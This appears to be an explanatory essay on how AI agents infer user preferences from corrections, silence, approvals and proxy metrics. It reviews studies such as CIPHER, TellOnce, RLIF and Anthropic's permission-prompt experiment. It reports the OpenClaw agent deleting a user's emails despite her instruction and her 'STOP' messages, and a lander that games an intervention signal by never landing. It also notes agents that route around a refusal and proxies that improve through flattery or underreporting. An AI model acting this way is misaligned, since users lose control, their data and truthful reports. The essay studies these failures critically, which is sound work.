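An agent that picked the most likely reading of the correction would avoid early flights on the next work trip, at an expected cost of $12. Ignoring the correction would have an expected cost of $7. If a question costs $5, as in the earlier examples, asking is cheaper than either. With these costs, the agent should ask when *p* is between 50% and 87.5%, so it should ask about the work trip and leave the holiday unchanged.

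If the agent doesn't ask, a second complaint can remove much of the doubt about how far the first was meant to reach. Suppose the user also complains about a 6 a.m. flight on her next work trip. The chance of that might be 20% if she had meant only the first trip, and 90% if she had meant work trips in general. The probability that the correction covers work trips in general then rises from 70% to 91%, and the agent can apply it without asking.

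The 80% threshold is based on a single booking, but an unnoticed error tends to repeat. If a wrong rule would cost her $40 on each of five bookings before anyone noticed, the threshold rises to 95%. The agent can lower the threshold by telling her what it did, for example "I left out a 6:10 flight that was $40 cheaper". If she can then fix a wrong guess for the same $10 as any other correction, the threshold falls to 50%.

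### One-off requests, exceptions and drift

Later signals may contradict a rule the agent already has. Suppose it has learned to book nothing before eight, and the traveller then asks for the 6:30 flight to Frankfurt, returning the same evening. This could be a one-off request, which leaves the rule unchanged. It could be a lasting exception to the rule, such as "except on day trips". Or it could be preference drift, in which case she no longer minds early flights and the agent should drop the rule.

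| Reading | Probability | Next day trip | Next longer trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off request | 45% | After eight | After eight |
| Exception for day trips | 45% | Early is fine | After eight |
| Drift | 10% | Early is fine | Early is fine |

Given these probabilities, the old rule is 90% likely to still hold for longer trips, so the agent should keep applying it to them. The rule is 45% likely to hold for day trips, so the agent should stop applying it there.

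It would take both her next day trip and her next longer trip to tell the three readings apart. In general, departures from a rule that happen in situations with a shared feature suggest an exception, and departures that all come after a certain date suggest drift. A single departure that never recurs was probably a one-off. Someone who gives two signals a year may take years to show such a pattern.

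A user's wording can quickly show how long a correction should last. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has asked for concise answers. "Be detailed this time" changes only the current task, while "from now on, be more detailed" replaces the old preference.

How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on the kind of preference. If the agent starts with 95% confidence and the preference changes about once in 40 bookings, the rate assumed earlier, its confidence falls below 80% after seven bookings without new evidence. If the preference changes about once in 400 bookings, this takes 69 bookings. A dislike of early mornings probably changes less often than a preference for whichever airline had the best lounge last year. The PAHF experiments showed that agents still need corrections when a preference changes without warning.

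### CIPHER and similar situations

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early way for an agent built on a language model to learn what a user wants in different situations. The agent is a writing assistant whose user edits its drafts before using them. It tries to limit the total number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user inserts, deletes or replaces.

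In their framework, PRELUDE, the agent uses past edits to infer a written description of the user's preference in the current context, such as "bullet points, brief". CIPHER is an algorithm that does this in six steps:

1. The agent converts the new context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar past contexts.
2. It retrieves the preferences stored with them. If there are several, a language model merges them into one description.
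3. It writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft, or leaves it alone.
5. If the edit is substantial, a language model proposes a preference that would explain it. If the user changed little or nothing, the agent keeps the description it used.
6. It stores the result with the context for later use.

The underlying model never changes, and the user can read the stored descriptions. Step 5 treats small edits separately because they indicate that the draft already suited the user, but a model that had to explain them would infer that she had no preference.

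Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, with GPT-4 as a simulated user. Each task ran for 200 rounds. The user's preference depended on the source of the text, which the agent never saw. She wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages, for instance, and a playful story for children when the source was a news article. The table gives the total number of tokens edited:

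| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for all texts, inferred from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for all texts, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER (best version for each task) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Agent given the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third on summaries and by 73% on emails. The other two methods also learned from edits, but they ignored scope and applied one preference to every document. As a result, their summaries needed 20% to 35% more editing than if they had learned nothing. A single preference still helped on emails, where the preferences seem to have had more in common.

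CIPHER has no explicit notion of scope. It applies a preference to contexts it measures as similar, and that measure may pick up the wrong feature. In September the traveller replaced a one-stop flight with a direct one. If that was for a work trip to Madrid, CIPHER might apply the preference for direct flights to a holiday in Madrid but not to a work trip to Oslo. Gao and colleagues tried two ways of representing contexts, and each did better on one of the tasks.

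Three people also edited outputs to fit assigned preferences, and they changed about twice as much in CIPHER's outputs as in those of an agent that knew the preference (211 tokens against 98). The larger problem for a case like the traveller's is the amount of feedback, since the simulated user reviewed 200 drafts and corrected every one that didn't fit its preferences.

### TellOnce

CIPHER puts a preference in the agent's prompt, but the agent may not follow it. Zhou and colleagues call this the access–compliance gap. They measured it with 32 long transcripts from one programmer, who had used coding agents daily for about two months. The transcripts contained 142 cases in which the agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction the programmer had made.

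They turned 19 of these cases into test tasks, with 29 checks on matters such as whether the agent removed its temporary files. The request in each task left out the preference that the checks would test. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions:

| What the agent had to go on | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a system that stores past interactions and retrieves relevant ones | 42.5% |
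| Written rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 written rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, compiled with explicit checks | 70.1% |

Even when the models were given every rule, they failed 45% of the checks. Leaving out the irrelevant rules made no real difference, so distraction by other rules probably wasn't the main cause. Agents often acknowledged a correction, or even repeated it in their plans, but then didn't carry it out. In other cases, they treated the preference as less important than finishing the task.

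Each compiled rule includes when it applies and what counts as following it, and a separate checker tests the agent's work against the rules. Some of the 15-point gain is to be expected, since the checker looks for the same preferences as the final marking. The absolute figures are also based on one programmer's habits and a small sample of 19 tasks.

#### From correction to rule

TellOnce, a system built by Zhou and colleagues, produces such rules from conversation. A language model first checks each user message for signs of a correction. If it finds any, it uses the recent conversation to identify what the user rejects, what she still accepts and what should change in future. It must support these conclusions with exact quotations from her message.

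TellOnce then decides whether the requirement should outlast the task. In one example, "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a project-wide rule after one mention. (A dependency is outside code that a program relies on.) TellOnce compares each lasting requirement with the rules it already has, and may revise or replace one of them instead of adding another. An exception stays attached to the rule it limits. TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it.

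It next decides how to check each rule. Applied to flights, the four possibilities might look like this:

| What the traveller says | How TellOnce would use it |
|---|---|
| "Always book an aisle seat" | A short program checks the seat in the booking |
| "On work trips, nothing before eight" | A language model judges each booking, because the rule has a condition |
| "Keep me away from noisy passengers" | The agent sees the rule, but nothing checks it |
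| "Never like that again" | TellOnce leaves the rule inactive because its meaning is unclear |

Before activating a check, TellOnce generates three to nine examples, some that follow the rule, some that break it and some that it doesn't cover. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers, and the check must give the right result on all of them. In a test with 31 rules, TellOnce correctly wrote no checks for the 19 that it couldn't judge from the available evidence. Eight of the other 12 got a check that passed.

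During later tasks, TellOnce gives the agent the relevant rules and can check its work before it acts, after it produces a file, and before it delivers its reply. A failed check can block the action or make the agent revise its work, up to three times per user request. For a booking agent, the check before the action matters most, because TellOnce can't undo a ticket purchase. The user's instructions in the current task override any stored rule.

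Zhou and colleagues tested TellOnce's decisions about scope on 192 instructions, made by wording 24 behaviours in eight ways each. TellOnce stored none of the 48 instructions that applied to one task only, and it accepted 113 of the 120 that should have lasted. It put off a decision on all 24 instructions that didn't make clear when they applied, while a version that used Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on only 18. The researchers wrote these instructions so that the right answer followed from the wording, but real corrections are often vaguer. On 16 corrections from real logs, TellOnce chose the right kind of update 15 times, and in 13 of those it also identified the right existing rule.

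This caution protects users from wrong rules that they would never notice, but it also means TellOnce might learn nothing from the traveller's whole year. "Not this early" doesn't give a time or a type of trip, so TellOnce could well set it aside. In September she cancelled and rebooked without comment, and TellOnce learns only from what users say. CIPHER would at least have tried to infer a reason for the change.

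#### Results across three models

The main experiments used two benchmarks. In ClawArena, an agent answers questions and edits files while the information in its workspace changes. The other was the set of travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena, which tests agents' memory. Three simulated users corrected the agent during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and gave the agent new tasks without further corrections. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference. PGMem, which links memories to a profile of the user, was the strongest of the other systems.

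| Model and benchmark | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, travel | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, travel | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, travel | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 |

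TellOnce had the fewest violations in all six rows, and its task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative. Its lead of 3 points over PGMem with GPT-5.6 Sol on travel is smaller than the variation between the three users, so it may be due to chance. The other leads are between 18 and 43 points.

TellOnce's checks helped much more on ClawArena than on travel planning. When the agent received the relevant rules as plain text, with no checking, it violated preferences on 50% to 85% of ClawArena questions, and the full system lowered this by 15 or 16 points. On travel planning, the text alone reduced violations to 14% to 17%, and the rest of the system lowered them by at most another 2.7 points. For an agent that books flights, turning a correction into a clear rule may therefore bring most of the benefit.

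The agent still broke a preference on more than a third of ClawArena questions with either GPT-5.6 model, and on more than two thirds with Claude Haiku 4.5. TellOnce also gets worse at finding the relevant rules as they accumulate, selecting 93% of those it needed with 47 rules but only 80% with 497.

These results also depend on plentiful feedback from simulated users, who could correct the agent up to 240 times during learning on ClawArena and 211 times on travel planning. Zhou and colleagues tested their simulation procedure against 790 moments from the logs of five researchers. It predicted well when a person would correct the agent, but it identified the preference behind the correction only two thirds of the time.

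A further weakness is that one model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, wrote TellOnce's rules, ran the language-model checks and judged the final violations. If it misreads a preference the same way when checking and judging, TellOnce gets credit for satisfying the misreading. Having people judge a sample of the outputs would show how much this affects the results.

### The OpenClaw inbox

TellOnce doesn't store instructions that apply only to the current task, but those instructions still have to last until the task ends. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her computer. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails without her approval. Messages from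 her phone, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

Yue said the same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary when it approaches the amount of text a model can process at once. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports her explanation, which no independent investigation seems to have confirmed. Losing the instruction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop.

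The agent's own account doesn't show whether the summary kept the instruction. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes its reply when Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question repeated the instruction, so the agent could have answered this way even if the summary had left it out.

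Accounts also differ on what the agent deleted. The AI Incident Database records only that it "attempted to delete emails". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, in a summary marked as AI-generated, says it deleted hundreds. The agent claimed to have trashed and archived hundreds. Fortune (2026) reported that Yue lost her entire inbox. None of these accounts gives a count from the mailbox.

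#### How often compaction loses instructions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b. They gave it an inbox and almost the same instruction, and compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens. They then told the agent to continue, but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

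The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). In the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing, it deleted emails in 28 (37%). This makes Yue's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. As in the TellOnce diagnostic, the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was in context.

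In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions like this into long conversations and found that only 17% survived compaction on average. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) took 269 instructions from 44 of the real coding sessions in *SWE-chat* and found that 81% survived the next compaction. Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests. Wang and colleagues mostly used small open models, and they placed a single instruction at the start of a long conversation that had little to do with it, whereas programmers' instructions tend to concern the task at hand.

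In real sessions, compaction lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summary keeps what the agent needs to continue, and it can continue without an instruction like "don't touch that file". The agent can also work out what it was building from the files it has written, but a correction about how it should behave may exist only in the conversation.

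The losses accumulate because each new summary draws on the last one. In one benchmark, the agents had three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules, and the tenth omitted 1.9. Models differed widely: Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

One remedy is to store instructions outside the conversation. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that Yue's instruction was only in the chat, while text in OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction. Wang and colleagues automated this with a small model that reads each user message, copies any lasting instruction to a separate list and attaches the list to every summary. More than 90% of instructions then survived. When the agent had to choose between an action that followed the instruction and one that broke it, it followed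 the instruction 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%.

Those questions had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The 13 sessions in which the agent deleted emails straight after a reminder are a better guide to how it behaves with real tools. It would be safer for the email program itself to require the user's approval for actions she can't easily reverse, since that works whether or not the agent remembers what she said.

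## What silence and routine approval mean

The traveller said nothing about thirty-eight of her forty bookings. If the agent ignores those bookings, it discards most of its experience with her. If it counts them as successes, it assumes that she looked at each one and would have complained if it were bad.

### The evidence in one silence

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the traveller likes aisle seats, and it books one. Let *m* be the probability that she looks at the seat, and *r* the probability that she corrects a fault once she has seen it. If the aisle seat is wrong for her, she stays silent with probability 1 − m × r. If it is right, she has nothing to correct and always stays silent. By Bayes' rule, her silence multiplies the odds that the seat is right by

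1 / (1 − m × r)

If she looks at one seat in five and corrects 70% of the faults she sees, this factor is 1 / 0.86, or 1.16. The odds rise from 4:1 to about 4.65:1, and the agent's belief rises from 80% to 82%. Ten independent silences multiply the odds by about 4.5 and raise the belief to 95%.

The factor differs between the choices in a single booking, because she notices some of them more than others. She can hardly miss the departure time, but she may read the fare conditions only when she needs to change a flight. With *r* at 0.7 throughout, the agent's 80% belief would change like this:

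| Choice | How often she looks | Factor per silence | After one silence | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure time | Always | 3.33 | 93% | Over 99.9% |
| Seat | 1 in 5 | 1.16 | 82% | 95% |
| Fare conditions | 1 in 50 | 1.01 | 80% | 82% |
| Leaving out cheaper flights | Never | 1 | 80% | 80% |

Corrections are much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose she objects to 1% of the seats that suit her, perhaps by mistake. An objection then multiplies the odds that the seat is wrong by 0.14 / 0.01, or 14, and it takes about nineteen silences to cancel one objection.

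The figure of 95% after ten silences holds only if the silences are independent. Suppose half of all travellers look at 40% of their seats and the other half never look, and the agent doesn't know which kind of traveller it has. One silence still multiplies the odds by 1.16, but ten raise the agent's confidence only to 88%. No number of silences can raise it above 89%, because a traveller who never looks would be silent even if every seat were wrong.

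The agent can't work out m × r by counting corrections, either. The traveller corrected two of forty bookings, which would mean two were faulty if she catches and corrects every fault, but about fourteen if m × r is 0.14. To tell a good agent from an inattentive user, someone has to check some of the bookings she didn't comment on, for instance by asking her about a few chosen at random.

### Users who praise

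This calculation assumes that the traveller never comments on a good booking. Some people do the opposite. A dog trainer may give a treat for every correct response and ignore the wrong ones, so a dog that gets nothing has probably made a mistake.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built a model that covers both habits. A trainer says nothing about an action she thinks is right with probability μ₊, and nothing about one she thinks is wrong with probability μ₋. She misjudges the action with probability ε. Silence then multiplies the odds that the action was right by

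[(1 − ε) × μ₊ + ε × μ₋] / [ε × μ₊ + (1 − ε) × μ₋]

This becomes the traveller's formula when ε = 0, μ₊ = 1 and μ₋ = 1 − m × r. For a dog trainer who never misjudges and has μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, the factor is 1/9, so silence from this trainer is strong evidence of a mistake.

In two online studies by Loftin and colleagues, people taught a simple behaviour to a virtual agent. In 125 of 227 training sessions, they usually rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones. They usually responded to both in 93 sessions and mainly punished in only 6. People who delegate a task probably behave differently, since they aren't trying to train anything and few would write "well done" after every booking. But a little praise is enough to change the result. If the traveller thanked the agent for 30% of good bookings, the factor for a silence would be 0.7 / 0.86, or 0.81, and the agent's belief would fall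 from 80% to 77%.

An agent can estimate these habits during training. Loftin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that infers the trainer's strategy, and found that it needed less feedback than methods that treat feedback as a numerical score. The habits can also change. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a strategy in which the trainer gradually stops praising good actions as the agent adopts them. So a missing "thanks" that might be a bad sign in the first month might mean nothing by the sixth.

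### The unbroken vase

People also reveal preferences by what they leave intact. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that a robot arriving in someone's home finds it already arranged to suit the occupants. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The vase is unbroken although she has been walking around the room for some time, so the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it.

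The calculation is similar to the one for silence. Suppose a person who didn't care about the vase would have a 10% chance of breaking it on each crossing, and a person who cared would never break it. One crossing that leaves the vase intact multiplies the odds that Alice cares by 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, and twenty such crossings multiply them by about 8.2. If her route never passes the vase, the odds don't change.

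Shah and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It models Alice with a version of the exponential choice model and looks for the reward function θ that makes the observed state *s*₀ most probable:

p(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

The sum covers every sequence of actions that could have led to *s*₀. The robot then adds the inferred reward function to the one in its instructions, using a weight that sets how much each counts.

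The researchers tested RLSP in small simulated grid worlds, where it avoided the vase. In another room, it found two apples in a basket that had started empty and picked more without being told to. In a third, Alice had used up a battery to keep a toy train running, and RLSP did the same when the train needed power. Two methods that only penalised changes to the room couldn't learn to pick apples, and they let the train stop unless their instructions mentioned it.

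RLSP failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. It inferred almost nothing about broken vases, and the robot walked through this one. (It avoided the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because some of the routes it then considered would have passed the vase.)

How long Alice has been in the room also matters. The longer the vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that she cares about it. But if she has picked only two apples in a hundred steps, she probably doesn't care much about apples. Likewise, if the traveller's colleagues can add meetings to her calendar and her Monday mornings have stayed empty for two years, she is probably protecting them. But if she has held an airline lounge pass for five years and used it twice, the agent shouldn't pay more for an airport with a good lounge.

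An agent could easily read too much into a user's records. An airline profile, for example, may list a window seat only because the website filled it in. RLSP avoids this mistake because it is given an exact model of how its world works, so it can infer which features a person must have brought about. Shah and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, and they say the same of their hand-written list of features that a reward function could use.

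### Learning from takeovers

Robotics researchers have made the most use of silence, because a person who supervises a robot can take the controls at any moment. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a supervisor who doesn't take over has implicitly labelled the robot's actions "good enough". The method learns a score for how bad each action is. It trains the scores to fall below a threshold for uninterrupted actions and above it for actions just before a takeover. It also teaches the robot to copy what the supervisor did at the controls. In a driving task, the robot learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert driving.

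"Good enough" is a weaker label than "best". The supervisor in this method lets the robot continue even when she would have acted differently herself. Similarly, the traveller may take a flight she would have ranked third. Her silence is some evidence that the flight was acceptable, but not that she would have picked it.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains a robot with reinforcement learning instead of having it copy the supervisor. The robot receives a reward of −1 for the action just before a takeover and 0 for every other action, so it learns to avoid takeovers. The supervisor therefore needs to recognise bad driving but doesn't have to drive well.

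Most of their supervisors were simulated. Each intervened with a probability of about 95% when the robot's action was clearly worse than the supervisor's own, and about 5% otherwise. With such a supervisor, one silence multiplies the odds that an action was good by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, and would raise an 80% belief to nearly 99%. For comparison, Luo and colleagues also had supervisors intervene at random moments. The table shows average scores over three levels of supervisor skill, where 100 matches a reference expert:

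| Task | Interventions on bad actions | Interventions at random |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 78 | 35 |
| Two-legged walking | 104 | 67 |
| One-legged hopping | 109 | 91 |

Good timing helped on every task, although the random results for walking varied widely. Random interventions contain no information about which actions were bad, so the score of 91 for hopping must have come largely from something else, probably the examples in the training data. The method also did worse when the supervisor judged the robot's actions less accurately.

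Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise a real robot arm, which learned within about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time. That person watched the arm throughout, whereas the traveller delegates her bookings so that she doesn't have to watch.

#### What avoiding takeovers leaves open

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show what can go wrong when a supervisor objects to only a few things. They trained a simulated lunar lander under a supervisor who intervened only if it descended too fast near the ground. With Luo and colleagues' method, the lander learned to stay away from the ground, so the supervisor never intervened and the lander never landed.

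They represent each way of behaving as a point in a many-sided shape, positioned by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The ways of behaving that attract the fewest interventions form one face of that shape. If the supervisor stops every departure from the best action, the face shrinks to a single point. If she stops only one particular mistake, the face is large and contains a lot of useless behaviour, which her silence does not distinguish from useful behaviour.

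Their remedy, RIFT, starts from an existing policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as one that the robot learned by imitating people. At each step the robot loses reward for

(chance of an intervention) + ω × (departure from the existing policy)

where ω sets the balance between the two. RIFT landed successfully, and it beat the older method across several tasks and kinds of supervisor, most clearly when interventions were uninformative and the starting policy was good. When the researchers built a starting policy that contained no information beyond the interventions themselves, RIFT barely improved on it. All the supervisors were simulated. For the traveller, the equivalent is to begin with what most travellers want and depart from it only where her corrections require.

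#### When people take over

Real supervisors respond less reliably to single bad actions than the simulated ones do. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not the person took over. People tended to take over when progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps.

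A user's silence after an action is therefore weak evidence about that action, because people let bad actions pass while the task as a whole is going well. It is better evidence about the agent's recent work overall. If the traveller behaves the same way, her cancellation in September may have been partly a response to several mediocre bookings over the summer.

Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that intervenes when progress stalls. Unlike the older kinds of simulated supervisor, it ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did. The match is encouraging, but it comes from a small pilot, and the researchers had tuned the simulation to data from real people.

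The participants' corrections were also worse than the actions of a well-trained robot, so Q-OIL, the training method in the same paper, treats a correction as a suggestion. It gives the robot a bonus for trying what the person did, and the bonus shrinks as corrections become rarer. It also keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier steps, where it would reward the robot for getting into situations that need correction.

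### Attention, effort and politeness

People also stay silent for reasons unrelated to the quality of the agent's work, which limits what the agent can learn from silence. When the traveller is busy, for example, *m* falls. If she looks at one seat in twenty during a hectic month, a silence shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.04.

Correcting the agent also takes effort, valued earlier at $10 per correction, so she has little reason to complain about a flight that is $8 worse than it should have been. Thirty-eight such flights would cost her $304 over the year without her complaining once. The value of *r* should therefore depend on the size of the fault.

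Politeness also lowers *r*, because some people dislike complaining, even to software that writes like a person. If the traveller corrected only 20% of the faults she saw, ten silences about her seat would raise the agent's belief to 86% instead of 95%. An agent that used the same *r* for everyone would be too confident in its beliefs about its most polite users.

Silence can still be useful evidence. As long as she doesn't praise good bookings, the factor can't fall below 1 unless she objects to good bookings more often than bad ones. The danger is giving silence too much weight. Suppose the agent assumes that she mistakenly objects to 1% of good seats and that she looks at every seat, when she actually looks at one in five. After ten silences, it would take four corrections to bring its belief in aisle seats below 50%. At two corrections a year, that is two years of wrong seats. With the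 right value of *m*, a single correction would bring the belief down to 54%.

### Approving without reading

An approval may not be better evidence than silence, even though the user has to do something to give it. Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, and the user clicks to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. By contrast, they reject 39% of the work plans that Claude Code presents.

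If nearly all the commands are harmless, as Anthropic thinks likely, a careful user would approve nearly all of them, so the 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people click without reading. The company therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more prompts.

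These figures give a rough value for an approval. If a user approves a safe command 97% of the time and a dangerous one 86.4% of the time, an approval multiplies the odds that the command is safe by

0.97 / 0.864 = 1.12

An approval would raise a belief that a command is safe from 80% to 82%, about the same increase as from the traveller's silence about a seat. After fifty prompts, an approval multiplies the odds of safety by only about 1.02. A refusal is more informative because it multiplies the odds of danger by 0.136 / 0.03, or about 4.5.

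The calculation combines the 97% from real users working on their own projects with the 86.4% from testers in an environment set up for the study. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they knew that someone was evaluating them. If real users caught half of all dangerous commands, the factor would be 1.94. The 97% matters less, because even if users approved every safe command, the factor would be only 1.16 with the testers' 86.4%.

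Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission prompts with automated checks, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. The effect is too large to dismiss easily, but an independent study with developers working on their own code would give a better estimate.

Even an attentive approval of a command would be weak evidence of a user's preferences. The testers had to notice danger, but a user who allows a command may still think the agent is solving the problem clumsily.

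#### Commands and plans

Users reject plans more often than commands, which suggests that approving a plan is more informative. If users reject only bad plans, a 39% rejection rate means they catch at least 39% of the bad ones. An approval would then multiply the odds that a plan is good by at least 1 / 0.61, or 1.64. For commands, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only 1.03. Anthropic doesn't report how often users reject plans they would have been happy with. If this happens often, the figure for plans would be lower.

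One reason for the difference may be what people get to see. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of edited files contain far more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains. Its researchers examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do. (Some reports involved both.)

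#### Approval fatigue

Users who receive too many prompts stop reading them, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which evaluated five commercial agents, warns that relying on users to approve actions makes users more likely to ignore warnings and grant too much access.

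Many users then stop the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. If an agent recorded every later command as approved, it would be counting actions that nobody had looked at. The user made one decision, possibly months earlier, and may have made it to avoid interruptions.

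Refusals can also mislead an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that when a user denies permission, agents typically look for another way to do the task. This is useful if she objected only to the method, such as opening a file with private data, but it can feel like overreach if she objected to the purpose. If the traveller won't let her agent charge a $900 flight to her credit card, the agent shouldn't try her debit card, because she may not want to buy the flight at all.

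## Proxy measures of the user's benefit

Developers need a number to train or judge an agent by, but neither silence nor a click on "allow" shows how much good the agent did. Nobody can directly measure how much better off a traveller is because software booked her flights. Developers therefore use a proxy measure, a measurable quantity that stands in for the user's benefit. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes a similar problem in delegated shopping, where the agent never observes what the user wants and so relies on stand-ins such as her prompts, past behaviour and demographic details.

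A developer might train or judge a booking agent on any of these:

| Proxy | Why it often tracks benefit | How it can improve without benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | People rate good trips highly | The agent sends a flattering message with the itinerary |
| Completed tasks | She wanted a flight and now has one | The agent books the first flight that fits the date |
| Time saved | She delegated to save time | The agent skips a comparison that would have saved her €100 |
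| Continued use | People leave services that treat them badly | Teaching another agent her preferences is too much trouble |
| Spending | People pay more for what they value | The agent picks more expensive flights |
| Fewer corrections | An agent that knows her makes fewer mistakes | She sees or reports fewer of the mistakes |

City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas* calls even time saved, seemingly the most harmless of these proxies, a weak measure of the user's benefit, because a user who buys hastily may only be acting on an impulse sooner.

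### Four ways to halve the corrections

Fewer corrections is a natural target for an agent that learns from sparse feedback. CIPHER tries to reduce the amount of text its user edits, and RLIF penalises a robot for each takeover. The number of corrections to expect in a year is

n × f × m × r

where *n* is the number of bookings the agent makes and *f* is the share with a fault. As before, *m* is the chance that the traveller sees a fault and *r* the chance that she then corrects it. At the earlier values of 20% and 70%, about fourteen of her forty bookings are faulty. The agent could halve her corrections in several ways:

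| What changes | Bookings | Faulty bookings | Faults she sees | Seen faults she corrects | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 14 | 20% | 70% | 2 |
| The agent learns her preferences | 40 | 7 | 20% | 70% | 1 |
| It attempts less | 20 | 7 | 20% | 70% | 1 |
| It reports less | 40 | 14 | 10% | 70% | 1 |
| Correcting it becomes harder | 40 | 14 | 20% | 35% | 1 |

Only learning her preferences improves the bookings. If the agent attempts less, she has to arrange twenty trips herself. The simulated lunar lander that stayed away from the ground is an extreme example of attempting less. In the last two rows, she takes as many bad flights as before. This can happen unintentionally. For example, a designer who removes the seat and fare conditions from a confirmation email to make it easier to read would see corrections fall and might conclude that the agent had improved.

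The developer can't distinguish these cases by the number of corrections alone. They would also have to count the trips that the agent declines and, as with silence, spot-check some bookings.

### From a reasonable proxy to a worse result

The general worry about proxies rests on four premises:

1. The developer optimises the agent for the proxy.
2. The user's benefit also depends on things the proxy leaves out.
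3. Those things compete with the proxy for limited resources, such as time or money.
4. The user's rare feedback doesn't restore them.

If all four hold, then beyond some point further optimisation makes the user worse off, even though the proxy keeps improving.

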